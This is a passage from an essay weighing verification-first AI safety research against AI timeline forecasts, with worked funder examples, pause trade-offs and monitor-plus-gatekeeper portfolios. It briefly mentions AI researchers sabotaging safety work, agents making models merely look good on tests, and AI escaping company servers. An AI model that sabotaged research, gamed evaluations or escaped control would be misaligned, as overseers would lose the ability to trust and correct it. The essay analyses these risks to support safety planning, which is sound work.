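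The same agents could also reduce the demand for verification. They work on the training that companies already use, and their computing costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. If they make ordinary alignment good enough, developers will see less need for a separate system of proofs. Developers may also become confident too early if the agents only make models look good on the tests.

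Completing a large programme would probably take many more than five agents. In another study, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. OpenAI has warned that people may struggle to monitor or direct research as AI does more of it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. People would need to keep control of the specifications even when the rest of the work moved too fast for them to follow. They would still need the assurance Greenblatt asked for, that the AI researchers were not sabotaging the work.

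### If present methods stall

The researchers could also gain time if today's AI never becomes as dangerous as they fear. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, expects the most dangerous AI to work more like a brain than like a language model. On his account, most of the human brain learns from scratch during a person's life, while older parts such as the brainstem supply innate drives that reward some outcomes and punish others. A brain-like AI would keep learning from experience and plan how to get whatever its built-in rewards favoured. Byrnes doubts that language models will reach the same point on their present path.

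If he is right, T for this kind of AI depends on discoveries not yet made, and a programme that looks far too late today may have plenty of time. The delay would also change which safety work looks most useful. Hobbhahn's plan relies on models that reason in words people can read, which a brain-like AI might not do, and the fixes Anthropic's agents found adjust language models. A gatekeeper that checks outputs does not depend on how the AI works inside, so proof tools, verified infrastructure and good models of power grids would all stay useful.

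Other verification work might not carry over to a new kind of AI. The tools in the neural network competition would need adapting if the new AI had a different structure. LawZero could still use its predictor as a guardrail, but its guarantee comes from training the predictor to answer without regard to the consequences of its answers. An agent that keeps learning from rewards for as long as it runs would have no such guarantee, and is close to the kind of long-term planner that Cohen wants to ban. A general theory of learning agents would fit better, provided its assumptions matched the new design.

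AI progress showed little sign of stalling in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited rapid progress in the company's internal research and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Astra is a product of present methods, so anyone who sets the threshold for T at AI that can attack well-defended computer systems has little reason to expect a second start. Byrnes's argument matters more to people who worry mainly about AI that could take over from humanity and think language models will stop short of that.

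Even for them, most of the extra years might come before anyone finds the right design, when verification researchers would not know what they were preparing for. Byrnes expects that once somebody has that design, it would take very little further research to get from an unimpressive early version to an AI far beyond human ability. Present AI could also shorten the time before the discovery, since companies would use it to look for the new design. Researchers who want to be ready would do best to start with work that does not depend on the design, such as proof checkers, secure hardware and precise descriptions of what people want to protect.

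## How beliefs about timelines decide the dispute

Nobody knows whether researchers will get the extra years that Byrnes describes. People in this debate express this uncertainty as a timeline, a probability distribution over the date when some stated AI capability arrives. The examples so far have used single dates for dangerous capability, such as 2029 or 2032. Someone who has only probabilities needs to estimate how likely a verified method is to be in time, which is the probability that M + L ≤ T + D.

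### Two funders and one method

Suppose two funders, Ruth and Karl, are considering the same verification-first programme. They agree about how fast the research will go but disagree about when dangerous capability will arrive. Ruth puts half her probability on 2028, while Karl puts half of his on 2045. The figures are invented, and the example allows only four arrival dates to keep the sums short.

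| Dangerous capability arrives | Ruth's probability | Karl's probability | Chance the method is in use by then | Same chance after a three-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 2031 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 2036 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 2045 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Each funder multiplies the probability of each date by the chance that the method is in use by then, and adds up the results. For Ruth this gives

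**0.50 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.85 ≈ 0.26**

Karl gets 0.62. He thinks the programme will probably be in time and she thinks it will probably be late, although they agree on everything about the method.

Ruth's answer is still about five times what she would get by planning only for 2028. Two-thirds of it comes from 2036 and 2045, and she gives those dates a combined probability of only one in four. If she funds the programme, it is mostly in case she is wrong about 2028.

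A pause that delays dangerous capability by three years raises Ruth's figure by 17 percentage points, to 0.44, and Karl's by nine, to 0.71. Ruth's rises more because the pause moves her most likely date from a year when the method is almost certainly unfinished to one when it has a one-in-four chance of being ready. By Karl's most likely date, the method would probably have been ready without a pause. Ruth therefore has a stronger reason than Karl to want a pause for the programme's sake, even though she has more reason to doubt the programme.

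A pause can also increase danger. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that superintelligent AI could reduce most other threats to humanity's survival, so postponing it leaves people exposed for longer to dangers such as synthetic biology. Delay then lowers the total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with the rest. Suppose AI carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction if verification comes late, and timely verification removes all of that risk. A three-year delay would reduce the risk from AI by 1.7 percentage points on Ruth's figures and 0.9 on Karl's. If those three years added one percentage point of risk from other sources, Ruth should want the pause and Karl should not, unless it achieved something besides verification.

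### If faster AI means faster proofs

These calculations treat T and the progress of verification as independent, but both depend on how quickly AI improves. The agents that wrote the xv6 proof run on the same models that bring dangerous capability closer. If dangerous capability arrives in 2028, AI will probably have improved quickly and given verification researchers good help, whereas if it arrives in 2045, they will probably have had worse help for most of that time.

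To allow for this, suppose the chances that the method is in use on the four dates are 0.15, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.70. Ruth's figure rises to about 0.32 and Karl's falls to about 0.56, so the gap between them narrows from 36 percentage points to 24. In the extreme case, verified methods would be ready two years after dangerous capability, whenever it came. Ruth and Karl would then have nothing to disagree about, because the method would be late unless there were a pause of at least two years.

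The real connection is probably looser. AI has sped up proofs far more than modelling, so many programmes would still have unfinished world models if T came early. Access to the best models also matters. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's point that AI companies have more powerful models internally than the ones they sell. If a company reaches dangerous capability early by keeping its best models for its own research, verification researchers elsewhere will have to use weaker ones.

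### The forecasts after November 2026

Ruth's and Karl's probabilities were invented, but professional AI forecasters disagree at least as much. Their forecasts also changed sharply in November 2026, after a report by METR. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI.

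Five days later the AI Futures Project published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's figures to mean that progress at Anthropic is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. In August even their most aggressive forecast had given a speedup that large by November less than a 4 per cent chance. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather rely only on its AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's median had been around 2030.

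Lifland and colleagues reached 2027 by several methods. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027. Self-reported productivity gains suggest mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their computer model that matched METR's estimate, the median fell to February 2027. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods depend on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic has published about itself. They also released the forecasts in a hurry and say there may be modelling errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusion.

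METR's estimate is very uncertain. The researchers would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and outsiders cannot judge the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. OpenAI then published richer data about itself. Mother Jones reports that, on a similar measure, OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress, though in many cases its staff valued AI help enough to use tens of thousands of dollars' worth a day.

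The technologist Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the popular forecasts depend too much on benchmarks. Benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, so they leave out much of the messy work people do. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. If Naam is right, dangerous capability may be further off, but so may useful AI help with world models, because working out how a power grid can fail is also messy work.

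The slowest of the well-known forecasts comes from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel defines AGI as AI that outdoes professionals in the top tenth of their field at non-physical work and costs no more than five times as much as they do (Lee 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*). Its median date for AGI is 2050. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) adds that this date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely. The panel answered in April and May, six months before METR's report.

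Recent history gives some reason to expect a date earlier than 2050. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies overestimated it only slightly. However, 18 months of fast progress cannot show when AI will outdo professionals in nearly every occupation at a reasonable price.

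| Who and when | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers a company would choose over the best human ones | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A general AI system, which must also be able to assemble a model car | October 2032 |
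| Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | AGI, as defined above | 2050 |

Ruth is therefore, if anything, less alarmed than the AI Futures Project, and the panel's median is later than any date Karl considered.

Forecasters also change their minds faster than a research programme can change direction. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said that its authors' timelines had not changed much, but three months later they shortened them dramatically. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and by the following October he was giving 2028 or 2029, as Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level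 AI could arrive by 2028* reports. A funder who followed every change would cancel a ten-year programme long before it produced anything.

### Dangerous at what?

Some of the disagreement about dates is about definitions. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted "AGI 2027" in October without defining AGI. Lee asks how anyone could score this prediction. Without a definition, a funder couldn't use it as a value for T either.

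If T means the arrival of AI that can attack well-defended computer systems, it may already have passed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to reach that level. Every verified method not yet in use is late for this threshold, so what matters is how much good it can still do. If T instead means the arrival of AI as broadly capable as the Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires, it may be more than 20 years away.

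Neither threshold is a good measure of danger. A government that wants to black out a rival's cities would be willing to pay fifty times a professional's wage for an AI's work, so a definition of AGI that limits cost might not be met until years after the harm. An AI also doesn't need to be able to assemble a model car to escape from a company's servers. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher quoted in NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*, calls AI's capabilities "spiky", because models can be superhuman at mathematics and still lack common sense. He is most concerned about persuasion, strategic thinking and cybersecurity in an AI that might not follow human intentions. Those three skills could make an AI dangerous even if it were still poor at most office work.

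Even researchers given the same definition evidently disagree about whether AI already meets it. In October, Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about systems that match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22 per cent thought such AI already existed, while 52 per cent thought it still needed a fundamental breakthrough. This was a small online survey, so the exact percentages mean little.

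Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several events that people may be timing, including the arrival of a capability, its first effects on the physical world, the start of AI research run by AI without people, and a "Point of No Return" after which human decisions no longer make a practical difference. The point of no return is the relevant deadline for anyone who hopes that developers will adopt a safety method that arrives late.

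The threshold must also match the method. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates discuss closed, well-understood domains when explaining why guarantees are feasible, but current and near-future AI in general when explaining why guarantees matter. He grants that these are often different people, but combining their arguments takes M from an easy problem and T from a hard one. A verified controller for the town's gas plant, for example, should be compared with the date when AI can threaten the grid.

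### Why a small chance of 2028 can deserve a large share

Some people say safety work should concentrate on short timelines even if long ones are more probable, because the world will be least prepared if dangerous AI comes soon. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half, and says any plan that needs more time than that "is not a good plan". Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, told an audience, speaking for himself, that there was a reasonable chance that a disaster would kill very large numbers of people within six months. Mother Jones describes the belief that danger is so near as an outlying view even among people who worry about extinction.

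Karl gives dangerous capability only a 0.10 probability of arriving in 2028. Suppose a pound spent on safety now does five times as much good if it arrives that year, because so few other people will have done any safety work by then. If AI arrives in 2045, others will have had nearly two decades to do the work, with better knowledge of the systems they face. Under this assumption, Karl should weight 2028 at 0.50 and the other three dates at a combined 0.90, so 2028 deserves about 36 per cent of his attention.

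This helps verification much less than it helps faster methods. Even if Ruth gives success in 2028 five times the weight, her total for the programme rises only from 0.26 to 0.36, and nearly half of that still comes from 2036 and 2045. For her, a monitor that has a 60 per cent chance of being ready by 2028 and is as useful as the verified method when it works would score 1.5 on that date alone, four times as much as the whole programme. For Karl, the monitor would score 0.30 in 2028 and the programme 0.64 over all four dates. He would need to know how well the monitor would work in later years before choosing, while Ruth could choose it with almost no such information.

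The factor of five is the weak point because nobody has measured it. Work aimed at 2028 may also do little good if nobody has time to use the results. Lifland and colleagues, who say companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, treat short timelines as a reason to pause. On Ruth's figures, a successful pause would also help verification more than any realistic speedup of the research.

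### Ord's argument for slower work

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), he forecasts when there will be AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80 per cent range runs from three to 100 years away. He argues that so many well-informed people disagree that nobody should be confident of a narrower range.

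Even forecasters known for short timelines used to be this uncertain. Ord shows Kokotajlo's distribution at the time for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work. The most likely single year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27 per cent chance that such AI would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10 per cent chance that it would take more than 25 years.

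Ord supports hedging against the early arrival of transformative AI, and wants governments and universities to do much more of it. But he suspects that people who already work on AI safety are betting on short timelines rather than just hedging against them. He once thought he had no time to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have much effect. Then he realised that he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at only one in five, so the risk of being late reduced the book's expected value by only a fifth.

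How much the risk of lateness reduces a project's expected value depends heavily on the timeline. Suppose a verification project will pay off in 2032. Karl gives a 75 per cent chance that dangerous capability will arrive after that, so for him the project has to be only a third more valuable than work that is useful straight away. Ruth gives a 25 per cent chance, so for her it has to be four times as valuable. Ord thinks a person's best option is often several times better than their second best, so even Ruth's threshold may be within reach. An expert in formal proof, for example, might well be four times as useful in verification as in red-teaming. Ord guesses that about half of people whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off should stick with it, though he wrote this before METR's report.

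In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord observed that people see distant dangers poorly, so research done too early may address the wrong problem or one that others would have solved anyway. He thought specific research done early could be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. ARIA's cancelled machine-learning team illustrates the risk, because general-purpose models were about to overtake its work.

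Other work is worth more if it is done early. Ord lists changing the direction of a field, improving one's own skills, and recruiting people who will do more work later. He later gave the example of AI governance, which was barely a field when its founder described it to him about ten years ago and now has hundreds of practitioners. He also thought that research that must be done in sequence might need an early start, though he was least sure of this. When he wrote the 2014 essay, the median expert expected roughly human-level AI in 2040, so most of the time for direct research still lay ahead.

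For verification, these considerations favour work on proof checkers and modelling languages, and training people to use them, because all of this would be useful whatever the AI of 2036 looks like. A detailed model of one company's current AI agents would soon be out of date, because the agents will change. The choice is harder for world models of grids and other infrastructure. Building them may take years of steps that must be done in order, which favours starting now, but nobody can be sure which infrastructure AI will threaten first. For someone as worried as Ruth, most of Ord's reasons for waiting no longer apply, because there may be no later chance to do the work better.

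### How large a share for verification

Ammann's argument for a portfolio depends less on agreement about dates. Like Dalrymple and colleagues, she wants a mix of research that is useful whenever dangerous capability arrives. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, she adds that guaranteed safe AI would take less work per system over time, because developers could check many successive AI systems against the same world model and specification.

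A commenter on her reply suggests treating each method as one imperfect layer among several, and judging it by how soon it can be ready and whether it fails in the same situations as the others. Suppose a monitor misses 10 per cent of dangerous actions, and a verified gatekeeper would catch four-fifths of those. With both in place, 2 per cent of dangerous actions would get through. On Ruth's original estimate, the gatekeeper has a 26 per cent chance of being ready in time, so she expects about 8 per cent to get through. Karl expects about 5 per cent. If the gatekeeper missed all the actions that the monitor misses, both would expect 10 per cent to get through, however early the gatekeeper was ready.

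The portfolio argument justifies some spending on verification even for Ruth. To decide how much, she would have to compare those two percentage points with what the same money could achieve by improving the monitor. Mowshowitz wants plans that work whether the crucial events come early or late, and he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. A programme consisting only of monitors might meet his demand for speed but leave no better method ready for 2036.

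### Disagreements that no date would settle

Bengio shares much of the objectors' sense of urgency, yet he wants LawZero to work towards guarantees instead of concentrating on the fastest available safeguards. This is partly because he expects his own M to be early, but he also accepts less risk than most of his critics. He told 80,000 Hours that current methods might succeed, but even a 1 per cent risk of disaster is too much for him.

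A company might agree with Bengio about every date and still accept methods that leave a 1 per cent risk. Hobbhahn, planning for 2027, chose monitoring and control, while Lifland and his colleagues, who now expect a superhuman AI researcher in the same year, prioritise a pause. People who choose differently may disagree about how well the alternatives work, how much risk is tolerable and whether governments can act, as well as how soon AI will be dangerous.

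The example of Ruth and Karl also assumed that the method can work. Suppose instead that both think there is only a 10 per cent chance that it can, and that the figures in the table are the chances of being ready if it can. Karl's 0.62 then falls to about 0.06 and Ruth's 0.26 to about 0.03. Someone with Ruth's short timelines who was sure the method can work would rate the programme's chances more than four times as high as someone with Karl's long timelines who shared this doubt. In this example, doubts about feasibility matter more than timelines.

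Dickson's doubts are mostly of this kind. He doesn't expect anyone to build a provably safe DNA synthesis machine, and giving researchers until 2060 would not answer him unless they found a way to model the human body or do without such a model. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro says that he and Tegmark never proposed to prove which sequences are safe. He says a board of biologists would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make any sequence that is not on it. That is much easier to verify, but the safety of the list would depend on the board's judgement.

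Hatfield-Dodds says in his comment that he would love to see a demonstration project, even if it meant losing a bet. For now he calls guaranteed safe AI "vaporware". Another commenter thought this unfair because the framework had only recently been published and several projects had only just received funding. The verified components that ARIA's cybersecurity teams are building may not change Hatfield-Dodds's mind. He would welcome more secure software, but he doubts that improving it counts as an AI safety agenda.
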